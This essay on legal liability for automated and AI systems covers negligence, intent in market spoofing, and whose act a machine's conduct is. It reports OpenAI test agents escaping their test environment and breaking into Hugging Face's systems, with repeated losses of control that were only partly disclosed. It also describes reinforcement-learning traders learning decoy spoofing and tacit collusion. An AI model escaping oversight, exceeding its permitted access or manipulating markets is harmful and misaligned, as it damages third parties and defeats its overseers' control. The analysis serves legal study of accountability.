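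When a car learns its responses from data, nobody selects the particular swerve it makes. The engineers chose the data and the tests, so the plaintiff would have to show that reasonable testing would have included a similar situation. A court that made no allowance for situations the engineers could not reasonably have anticipated would require perfect foresight of them, which is more than negligence law requires of anyone else.

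### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recorded action to the early hours of 9 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The episode lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

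The agents took one action every 22 seconds on average, though many worked at once and their pace must have varied. Knight's router completed trades roughly 30,000 times as fast. A person could not have approved every action without delaying the agents, but someone who checked their activity on the second day could still have prevented most of the intrusion.

OpenAI's oversight cycle was about eleven days, in an episode that ended after less than five. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not name a culprit. Forlini reports that OpenAI's employees began to see signs that an agent had escaped its test over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face was also slower than it wished. The intruder moved through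 its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is a negligence claim, and California is suing on behalf of the public rather than seeking damages for one injured company, but its factual allegations would suit a negligence case well.

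California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment. On this account, the fault lies in decisions people made well before 9 July and in the failure to monitor throughout. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only afterwards is no defence to such a claim, and California cites it as proof of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

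eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the agents' escape as a scenario that the developers had not anticipated. That could be true and California could still be right, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, whatever OpenAI's staff actually expected. Some plaintiffs go further. A nonprofit had already sued over the same attack, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a plaintiff proved that, the case would be about more than carelessness.

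OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. (It could not simply have blamed its agents, because a California statute bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.)

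The point about other laboratories could work against OpenAI, because if everyone in the industry knew that agents could behave this way, the risk was foreseeable. A common practice can also be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs at the time had none. OpenAI's recent improvements matter more to whether a court needs to order changes now than to how careful the company was before July. Still, California has not yet proved its allegations, and OpenAI may be able to show that its precautions were reasonable at the time.

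Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California is asking for court orders, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what counts as one violation, so a defendant would rather treat the whole episode as one act. In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000. If each of the 17,600 actions counted separately, each defendant would owe $44 million.

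### Errors that care does not prevent

In both cases, someone could have taken precautions. Yadav argues that in automated markets there will often be none to take, because every trading firm faces a trade-off between simple and sophisticated programs. A simple program stays within conditions that its makers can predict, but it earns little and is useful only over very short periods. A sophisticated program can handle more conditions and therefore has more ways to go wrong, such as misreading data or relying on a false assumption. A firm that chooses the sophisticated program hasn't acted unreasonably, so a negligence standard doesn't make it liable when the program fails.

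Similar programming makes it easier for an error to spread between exchanges, because one wrong price can produce the same response at many firms. Yadav adds that firms can't always tell in advance how large the damage (*L* in the Hand formula) will be.

Knight is a poor example of inherent error. The firm did not misjudge the market, and its router would have sent surplus orders even in a calm one. A second technician could have found the missed server without predicting anything. An order cap doesn't depend on predictions either, because it limits the damage whatever the cause.

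Yadav's doubts about deterrence are more convincing. Knight had $460 million of its own money at stake and still had not installed cheap controls, so the prospect of a penalty less than 3% as large could hardly have added much incentive. Her argument is stronger still for crashes in which every firm stays within its own limits but their combined reactions cause the damage. A court would struggle to find that any one firm's omission was unreasonable, and a cap at any single firm might have made no difference.

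In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst is more concerned with people who rely on an AI system's output, such as doctors and financial advisers. He argues that they often cannot foresee its errors, because the system works from statistical patterns that they can't inspect and that don't resemble human reasoning. A doctor may know that a tool is wrong in one case out of a hundred but be unable to tell which one. If relying on the tool was reasonable, she wasn't negligent, and the patient recovers nothing from her. Even a small risk can be foreseeable in law, but the patient still has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have caught the error.

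At Knight he could easily have done so. Nobody there foresaw that Power Peg would start up again, but the danger of a router sending too many orders was familiar, and the SEC already had rules about it. The defect was also in ordinary code that engineers could read and retest. A cap works on surplus orders because they can be counted, but it would not catch a wrong diagnosis, which may look exactly like a right one. Selbst's objection therefore applies most strongly to individual judgments and to the person who receives them. It applies less to a developer who could have measured the error rate, or to a hospital that bought the tool without asking for that rate.

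Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises a similar doubt about AI agents. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that they will harm outsiders, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Reasonable care does not eliminate the risks of driving either, so some remaining risk does not by itself show that negligence is inadequate. Much depends on how large that risk is. If OpenAI had isolated and monitored its tests with reasonable care and the agents had still broken into Hugging Face, a negligence claim by Hugging Face would have failed, and it would have had to pay for its own repairs.

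### Htin's proposed duties

Htin acknowledges many of these difficulties but would keep negligence and specify more clearly what it requires. A deployer would have to design supervision around what people can actually do. Staff would see when a system was operating outside the conditions it was trained for, and they would practise dealing with failures. In some jobs the deployer would also build in "friction", which slows the machine down by making a person do something first. A judge, for example, might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score.

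A developer would have to show that its system was technically robust. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management process, such as the one published by NIST, the American standards institute. Developers and deployers would have to monitor systems after release and report major failures and near misses to a central database.

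Knight was both developer and deployer, so all of these duties would have applied to it. The duty to design supervision properly would have helped most. Knight's staff were watching a screen that did not show the limits, and a single rehearsal might have taught them to disconnect the router before investigating. Friction would have been useless during trading, at 1,500 trades a second, but the same idea would have worked before trading, as a rule that a second technician must approve software before it goes live.

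The developer's duty looks less useful. Investigators could explain Knight's failure in detail, so the presumption would not have arisen. More worryingly, Htin would treat compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Htin would require documents proving that a developer had followed every step, but a firm can fully document even a superficial review.

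Reporting would have mattered mainly to other firms. Knight's $7.5 million mistake in October 2011 would have gone into the database, and after enough similar entries no broker could have called a runaway trading system unforeseeable. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI had likewise reported each serious incident as it happened, other AI developers would have had notice of the risk before running similar tests, and an injured company could have used that notice against them.

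## When the law requires intent

A court can find Knight Capital careless without knowing what anyone there intended, but fraud and market manipulation usually require proof of intent. Yadav explains that in American securities markets, the authorities must show that the defendant intended to deceive and disrupt trading. Courts don't recognise intent in a trading program, so prosecutors have to prove that a person had it.

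### Why the same order can be lawful or criminal

Suppose two traders each offer to buy 500 wheat contracts and withdraw the offer half a second later. One withdraws because he has just seen a forecast of rain. The other never meant to buy, and wanted demand to look strong while she sold. The exchange receives the same two messages from each.

A ban on cancelling orders would catch both traders and most of the rest of the market, since high-frequency firms reportedly cancel 98% of their orders. So when Congress made spoofing an offence in 2010, it defined the offence as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Other economic wrongs have similar rules. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites the legal scholar Peter Cane's point that torts involving market competition need a high standard of intent, because a lower one would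 stop acceptable business practice.

Different trading offences require different states of mind. Price manipulation requires a "purpose or conscious object" of influencing the price, according to a court decision quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, stated in 2013 that spoofing requires more than recklessness. But the statute that prohibits spoofing also prohibits reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, so a firm that trades recklessly may be liable near the close but not earlier in the day.

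### How prosecutors proved what Coscia meant

In the early spoofing cases, people planned the spoofing themselves. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, fined Trillium in 2010 after its traders entered large orders they meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Prosecutors had alleged that on the day of the Flash Crash his false orders made up about 29% of all sell orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index.

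Commodities trader Michael Coscia had already settled with the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority when a grand jury indicted him in 2014 on six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). He fought the charges at trial, but the jury convicted him on every count, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

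*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple's appeal court opinion upholding the conviction, describes one round of copper trading. Coscia offered five contracts for sale at slightly more than the market price. His program then created the appearance of demand by placing large buy orders at three rising prices, each closer to his own, and he sold his five contracts. Next, the program did the reverse. It offered 184 contracts for sale at falling prices until he could buy five for less than he had just received, and then it cancelled the large orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks, the program repeated the process tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

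Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), when someone filled part of one, or when the small order had traded in full. Law360 (2017) reported that Ripple, at the hearing, called this testimony critical to showing intent, and that lawyers thought the word "decoy" had probably helped the jury because it is easier to grasp than an algorithm.

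The trading records would have been strong evidence even without Park. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia replied that his orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them, as some traders did. When the CFTC asked why the software protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

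Coscia also argued that he was no different from other traders who cancel orders. Many lawful orders come with a plan for cancelling them. A fill-or-kill order, for example, lapses unless it is filled immediately and in full. Ripple answered that a trader who places such an order wants it to trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. His three conditions for cancelling them covered nearly every way they could have been filled.

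Coscia had decided what would happen to the large orders when he commissioned the software, and he still had that plan whenever the software placed one, so the prosecution did not need to show a fresh decision about each order. The speed also helped to convict him. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

A programmer may not share the user's purpose. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, with helping him spoof. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining counts, and prosecutors dropped the case.

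### A program that learns to use decoys

Now suppose nobody asks for a decoy. A firm builds a trading program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and rewards it only for profit. At first the program places and cancels orders of all sizes more or less at random. Some of its large buy orders happen to appear just before it sells. Other traders read them as a sign of demand and raise their bids, so the program earns more on those sales. It repeats whatever earned more, and within a few weeks it is trading much as Coscia did.

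In a hypothetical example, a trading program makes $30 on a sale if the price rises first and $10 if it does not. The price rises first in 20% of rounds when the program places only its sell order, and in 80% when it also places large buy orders. If somebody fills those buy orders, the program ends up with contracts it overpaid for.

| What the program does | Chance that the price rises first | Average cost of filled buy orders | Average profit per round |
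|---|---|---|---|
| Places the sell order alone | 20% | $0 | $14 |
| Adds large buy orders and cancels them | 80% | $2 | $24 |
| Adds large buy orders and leaves them open | 80% | $40 | −$14 |

The program can end up in the second row just by trying all three and recording how well each one does, without any concept of a decoy.

### What simulated traders have learned

Programs have learned comparable conduct in simulated markets. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) describes a simulated market with one manipulator and many ordinary traders. The manipulator also held contracts outside the market whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in the market. It followed either simple rules or a strategy learned by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. The other traders followed simple, partly random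 rules and did not try to predict one another.

The manipulator earned less from trading than it would have honestly, but a large gain on its outside contracts more than made up for this. Under what the researchers call natural assumptions, whoever held the other side of those contracts lost money. The researchers had given the manipulator a reason to move the benchmark, so the result does not show how often a program would come across such an opportunity by itself. The ordinary traders also could not learn to protect themselves, as real ones might.

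In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the American trading firm Jane Street of buying bank shares and futures to push up an index, while holding larger positions in options that would gain when the index fell back. Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trading as ordinary arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between related products. Every order in such a scheme can be genuine, in which case the dispute is over why the firm placed it.

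Programs can also learn to restrain competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several reinforcement-learning traders into a simulated market, each with the same private information about an asset's value. The traders kept their profits above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Azzutti (2024) reviews such research in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* and concludes that autonomous trading agents can manipulate markets or collude tacitly, regardless of what the people behind them intend.

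### What the programmer and the firm knew

If called as a witness, the firm's programmer would testify that he had asked the software to make money, which is a lawful purpose, and that nobody had mentioned decoys, and his emails would show the same.

Bathaee thinks intent rules fail mainly because an opaque program offers little evidence of a state of mind. Courts normally infer one from letters, emails and cross-examination, and from experience of how people behave. The program's conduct also reveals little about the people who built it, who may have been unable to foresee what it would do. He thinks the problem extends beyond rules about intended results. When a program makes the decision, it also becomes hard to satisfy rules that examine a person's reasons, and rules that let a claim go ahead only if there is evidence of intent, such as the American constitutional rule on discrimination.

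Bathaee is right about the programmer, but his argument is weaker when applied to the firm that runs the program, because a firm can learn what a program does without understanding why. Suppose the firm's compliance manager receives a report on a Monday, three weeks after launch, and leaves the program running until Friday. The report shows that other traders have been filling a third of the program's small orders but only one in a thousand of its large ones, and that the small orders tend to trade just after large ones appear on the opposite side.

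Before Monday, the worst that a prosecutor could probably prove is that someone at the firm was reckless about the risk of manipulation. Published simulations make that risk harder to deny, but recklessness is not enough for spoofing. From Monday onwards, the manager knows that the program will place large orders and cancel nearly all of them. English law can treat knowledge that a result is virtually certain as intent. American criminal codes usually separate knowledge from purpose, so her lawyer could argue that she knew about the cancellations but did not want them. *Coscia* does not settle that argument, because his purpose was plain. (Whether the manager's knowledge counts as the firm's is a question of attribution.)

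She could not have stopped any particular round, but she had four days to stop the practice. A trick that earns a few dollars at a time has to be repeated thousands of times to be worthwhile, so a firm has time to notice it. If a program needed only one large manipulative trade, the firm would not have that time.

The manager might prefer never to see the report. Ashton notes that courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding a fact, as equivalent to knowing it. Wilful blindness would cover a manager who gave an instruction to stop producing such reports, but probably not one who never thought of them.

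A prosecutor also cannot treat the manager as the program's accomplice for what it did in the first three weeks. Ashton explains that a person who encourages or assists a crime is guilty only if somebody else commits it, and a program cannot commit one. Someone who uses a program to commit a crime is guilty in her own right, but only if she intends to use it that way. If everyone at the firm was honest but incurious until Monday, nobody committed spoofing before then, even though the exchange received the same kind of orders that Coscia went to prison for.

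### A definition of intention for programs

Some researchers have defined intention in a way that applies to programs as well as people. The definition that others have built on most is in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They assume an agent that chooses whatever it expects to be best for itself, given its beliefs about causes and effects.

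Let U(*a*) be the profit that the program expects from choosing *a*. Let U(*b*, *X*ₐ) be the profit that it would expect from an alternative *b* if some outcome *X* still turned out exactly as it would have under *a*. For a single outcome, the program intends to affect *X* by choosing *a* when

U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, *X*ₐ) for at least one alternative *b*, and

U(*a*) > U(*b*) for every alternative *b*.

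In words, the program prefers *a*, but would have no reason to if *X* were going to turn out the same way regardless. The full definition also covers an agent with several reasons for acting. The intended outcomes are then the smallest group that together explain the choice, which excludes side effects.

In the trading example, *a* is adding large orders and cancelling them, *b* is placing the sell order alone, and *X* is whether the price rises. The program chooses *a* because it earns $24, while *b* earns $14. If the price were going to rise in 80% of rounds anyway, *b* would earn $26 and the program would choose it instead. The program therefore intends to affect the price.

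The spoofing statute is about cancelling, so a court would also need to compare *a* with leaving the large orders open. Here *X* is whether anyone fills them. Leaving them open loses $14 on average. If they were filled no more often than the cancelled ones, leaving them open would earn $24, the same as cancelling. The program therefore also intends to keep them from trading. A court that compared *a* only with placing the sell order by itself would have missed this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the answer depends on which alternatives and outcomes go into the model, and that people may disagree about both. In a trial, each side's expert would choose the comparison that suited the client.

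Ashton starts from criminal law and sets four conditions for direct intent. The agent must have had an alternative, must be able to observe the result, must have estimated that its act could cause the result, and must have aimed at the result. Ashton would treat the agent as having aimed at the result, even without any sign of desire, whenever it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result.

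That last condition is too broad. An insurance company that places a very large, genuine order to buy shares will probably push the price up, which it could have avoided by staying out of the market. Ashton's test implies that the company aimed at the rise, even though the rise costs it money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula avoids this mistake, because the company would still want the shares if the price were going to rise anyway.

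Ashton's account does better with side effects. His standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on it. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths and would plant the bomb whether or not they were on board, so the formula implies that he did not intend to kill them. Criminal law does treat the deaths as intended, under the doctrine of oblique intent, which covers a side effect that the defendant knows to be virtually certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this doctrine to the formal models without requiring knowledge of what the agent values. In the trading example, oblique intent could cover a pension fund's loss when it buys from somebody else at the raised price, because that loss follows from the program's success even though the program gains nothing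 from it.

### Testing a program for intent

To apply these definitions directly, a court would need to know what results the program predicted, but those predictions may not exist in any usable form. Ashton points out that some reinforcement-learning programs do not explicitly predict the results of their actions and store only an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring. Such a program may have learned that large buy orders bring high reward without representing anywhere that they raise the price.

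A test of behaviour avoids some of this difficulty. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes what it does. If the agent does change, it was acting to get that outcome. An expert could run the trading program in a simulated market where the price rises in 80% of rounds whatever the program does. If the program stopped placing large buy orders, that would be good evidence that it had placed them to move the price.

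Ward and colleagues also correct Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result, which can include results the agent cannot influence. Under the corrected definition, the program does not intend price rises that would have happened without it. Prices rise in 80% of rounds, but in 20% of rounds they would have risen anyway, so the program intends the rise in only 60%. The difference could matter to a court counting violations or estimating losses.

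The video game CoinRun, in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level, illustrates the test. Researchers moved the coin directly in front of a program trained on the ordinary game. The program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

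They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. The model was told to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana first. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, so it intended the intermediate step too. A written plan like this is closer to Park's testimony than any record a conventional trading program produces, though a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

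One trial of the test went wrong in a way that could help a defence lawyer. GPT-4 translated explosive-making instructions from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a simple application of the test would lead to the conclusion that it had translated the text in order to teach him. More probably, it refused because the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Fixing the price in a market simulation might likewise change other things the program responds to, and its reaction would then be weak evidence of intent.

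A court would need the exact version of the program that placed the orders. If the program kept learning after the event, the version running at the time of trial could behave differently. The simulated market would have to resemble the real one closely enough for the program to trade normally in it, and the experts would have to agree on which alternatives had been open to the program. All of this is possible if the firm keeps good records, so a firm that keeps poor ones would be harder to convict.

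Even a perfect test shows only what the program was doing, and the program cannot be a defendant. The result would still be useful evidence against a person who had seen it. Ashton suggests that an accepted definition would make it harder for owners to claim they did not know what their algorithm intended. Firms therefore have a reason to avoid testing their programs before launch, since testing may give them the knowledge that makes them guilty, and a strict intent rule protects a firm that stays ignorant.

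### Rules that do not depend on intent

That incentive is a good reason to have another rule alongside intent. Yadav objects that relying on intent catches only the obvious cases, such as Sarao's. Gregory Scopino's *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015) argues for making more use of duties to supervise. CFTC rules already require registered firms to supervise their business diligently. Under such a duty, the regulator would have to prove only that the firm should have been checking for decoys, not that anyone wanted them. The three weeks before the compliance manager's report would then matter a great deal, since a simple comparison of fill rates could have revealed the pattern in the first few days. But a supervision charge would accuse the firm of carelessness rather than dishonesty, and it would fail if the firm's checks were reasonable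 but missed the manipulation.

Bathaee would keep the intent tests but adjust them on a sliding scale. When a person makes the decision with help from an AI system, the ordinary test applies more or less as it does now. When the system acts autonomously, liability depends on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. In the example, the firm would do badly on limits and monitoring, because it rewarded the system only for profit and took three weeks to check on it. Bathaee rejects strict liability, arguing that people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. That argument is less persuasive here, since the firm did not need to foresee decoys in particular to limit large orders that the system nearly always cancels.

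In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that people could escape liability by using AI programs for acts that are unlawful only when intended. Because the programs act on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them, Ayres and Balkin would judge those people by objective standards. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that people intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their acts, regardless of their actual intent.

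English criminal law has tried a presumption of this kind. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a court could presume that a killer intended what a reasonable person would see as the natural consequences of his act. Ashton recounts that the law soon abandoned this position because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The precedent is a good reason not to imprison the compliance manager for what a reasonable manager would have foreseen, but a weaker reason not to make her firm give up its profits or pay a civil penalty.

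European Union law already makes roughly this division. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but authorities do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. A companion directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. The firm in the example could therefore face an administrative penalty for its first three weeks of trading in Europe, but probably not a criminal conviction.

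In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti argues that liability under the EU regulation can still fail to deter manipulation by AI. He finds the prohibitions uncertain and the enforcement too fragmented. He proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, stronger liability, supervision across markets and closer regulation of how firms develop their trading systems.

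If the law defines manipulation by harm, no one has to prove a state of mind, but the outcome depends on how harm is measured. One trading firm told Coscia's jury that it had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from another put its losses at probably "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". A loss of $480 is small, but it adds up over thousands of rounds. In Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation, manipulation raised the combined gains of everyone trading in the market, once the manipulator's profit on its outside contracts was included. A regulator who added up only those gains would have concluded that manipulation did no harm, because the total left out the losses of the people on the other side of the outside contracts, who were not trading in that market.

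## Whose act was it, and what caused the harm

A regulator that can win without proving intent still has to show that the misleading orders were the firm's and that they caused the loss. A trading firm can hardly deny that its orders are its own, because they reach the exchange under its name. Other companies can more easily argue that a machine acted on its own, or that somebody else was responsible for it.

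### Machines as tools

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. It told him he could pay the full fare and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page of the website stated the opposite, and the airline refused to refund him. He took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes.

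Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

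Sookman (2024) connects *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to older cases that treat a computer as the tool of whoever uses it. A tool has no will, so its results are attributed to its user. As one Canadian judge put it, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

Those cases don't fit AI perfectly. In one of them, from 1972, an American court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply, but nobody supplies the individual sentences that a language model writes. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether this difference matters, because Air Canada's chatbot reportedly did not use AI. A better justification for the result in *Moffatt* is that Air Canada had chosen to answer customers through a machine, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website less than another.

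Treating the answer as the airline's own did not by itself make the airline liable. Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, so he also had to show carelessness. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he didn't explain what it should have done. Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the chatbot, and arguing that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

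The tool theory works well for fast, high-volume systems because it doesn't require anyone to have seen the act. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, which it regarded as an expression of Google's own business. No staff could read all of those summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, calculates from a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, a figure that assumes every search produces a summary.

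### Machines as agents or employees

Schneier wants the law to treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company is responsible for its software as it would be for a human writer. Strictly speaking, a legal agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement of Agency*, an American summary of the law that courts often follow, excludes computer programs from being agents.

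Treating AI agents as employees could also hurt the people Schneier wants to protect. Suppose a company's travel clerk hacks into an airline's computers to get a cheaper ticket. The company will argue that the hacking had nothing to do with her job, and it may win. If an AI agent did the same thing and the law treated it as an employee, the company could make the same argument. It could not do so if the law treated the agent as a tool, because a tool doesn't have a job that its actions could fall outside.

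In one respect, plaintiffs would do better if courts compared software to an employee rather than a tool. An employer can be vicariously liable without having been careless, whereas someone who uses a tool is generally liable only if he was careless himself. But a court would then have to decide what carelessness means for software. It could compare the software with a reasonable person doing the same work or with other software, and those standards might differ greatly.

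Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard prefer to compare AI systems with dogs, according to Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They would classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone accountable controls it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is like a Pomeranian because it does limited damage and has an obvious owner. A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents without human control is a wolf. Farrar sees a version of this in the intrusion at Hugging Face, although those agents did have an identifiable owner, which California is now suing.

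Weinstock also worries about an agent that divides its task among thousands of other agents, so that no human can easily reconstruct what happened. A plaintiff may not need that reconstruction to show whose act it was if one company runs all the agents, but will need it if the agents belong to several companies that blame one another.

### Two companies and one rejection

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software. He alleges that he never got past its screening. One rejection arrived at 12:55 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023, although he had never applied for a job there.

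American statutes against discrimination by employers define an employer to include its agents. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons For Employers* (Horn, Mirmira and Hiebel, 2024) explains how Judge Rita Lin applied this definition in July 2024. She ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The agent in this theory is the company, so Lin did not have to treat a program as a person. She gave no weight to Workday's use of software, because distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". An employer's use of a spreadsheet to filter out people over 40 would be different, since a spreadsheet makes no decisions.

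Lin used an example to show why the agency theory was necessary. Suppose a developer knows that its software rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employer using the software does not. The employer has no intent to discriminate, and the developer is not an employer. An applicant cannot sue either of them for intentional discrimination unless the developer counts as the employer's agent.

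Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because, under the precedents that bound her, even awareness of a discriminatory effect was not enough. She allowed his claim of disparate impact, which requires proof that a practice had a significantly worse effect on a protected group but does not require proof of intent.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a judge allowed the claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports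 that Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that agency can only be judged job by job, because each customer configures the software and its recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because if a tool raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95%, both groups of employers would still mostly send rejections. Workday's stronger argument is that disparate impact claims depend on statistics, and the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

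### Finding a company's state of mind

It is often easier to establish whose act it was than whose knowledge counts. English courts have traditionally looked for a person senior enough to be the company's "directing mind". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that Tesco had a defence, because the fault was the manager's and he ran only one shop among hundreds, so he was not senior enough to count as the company.

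Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes are attributed to a company. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his or her authority. But the prosecutor still has to find a guilty manager. In a large company, many people may each know only a harmless part of a transaction, and automation can remove the last person who would have seen the whole of it.

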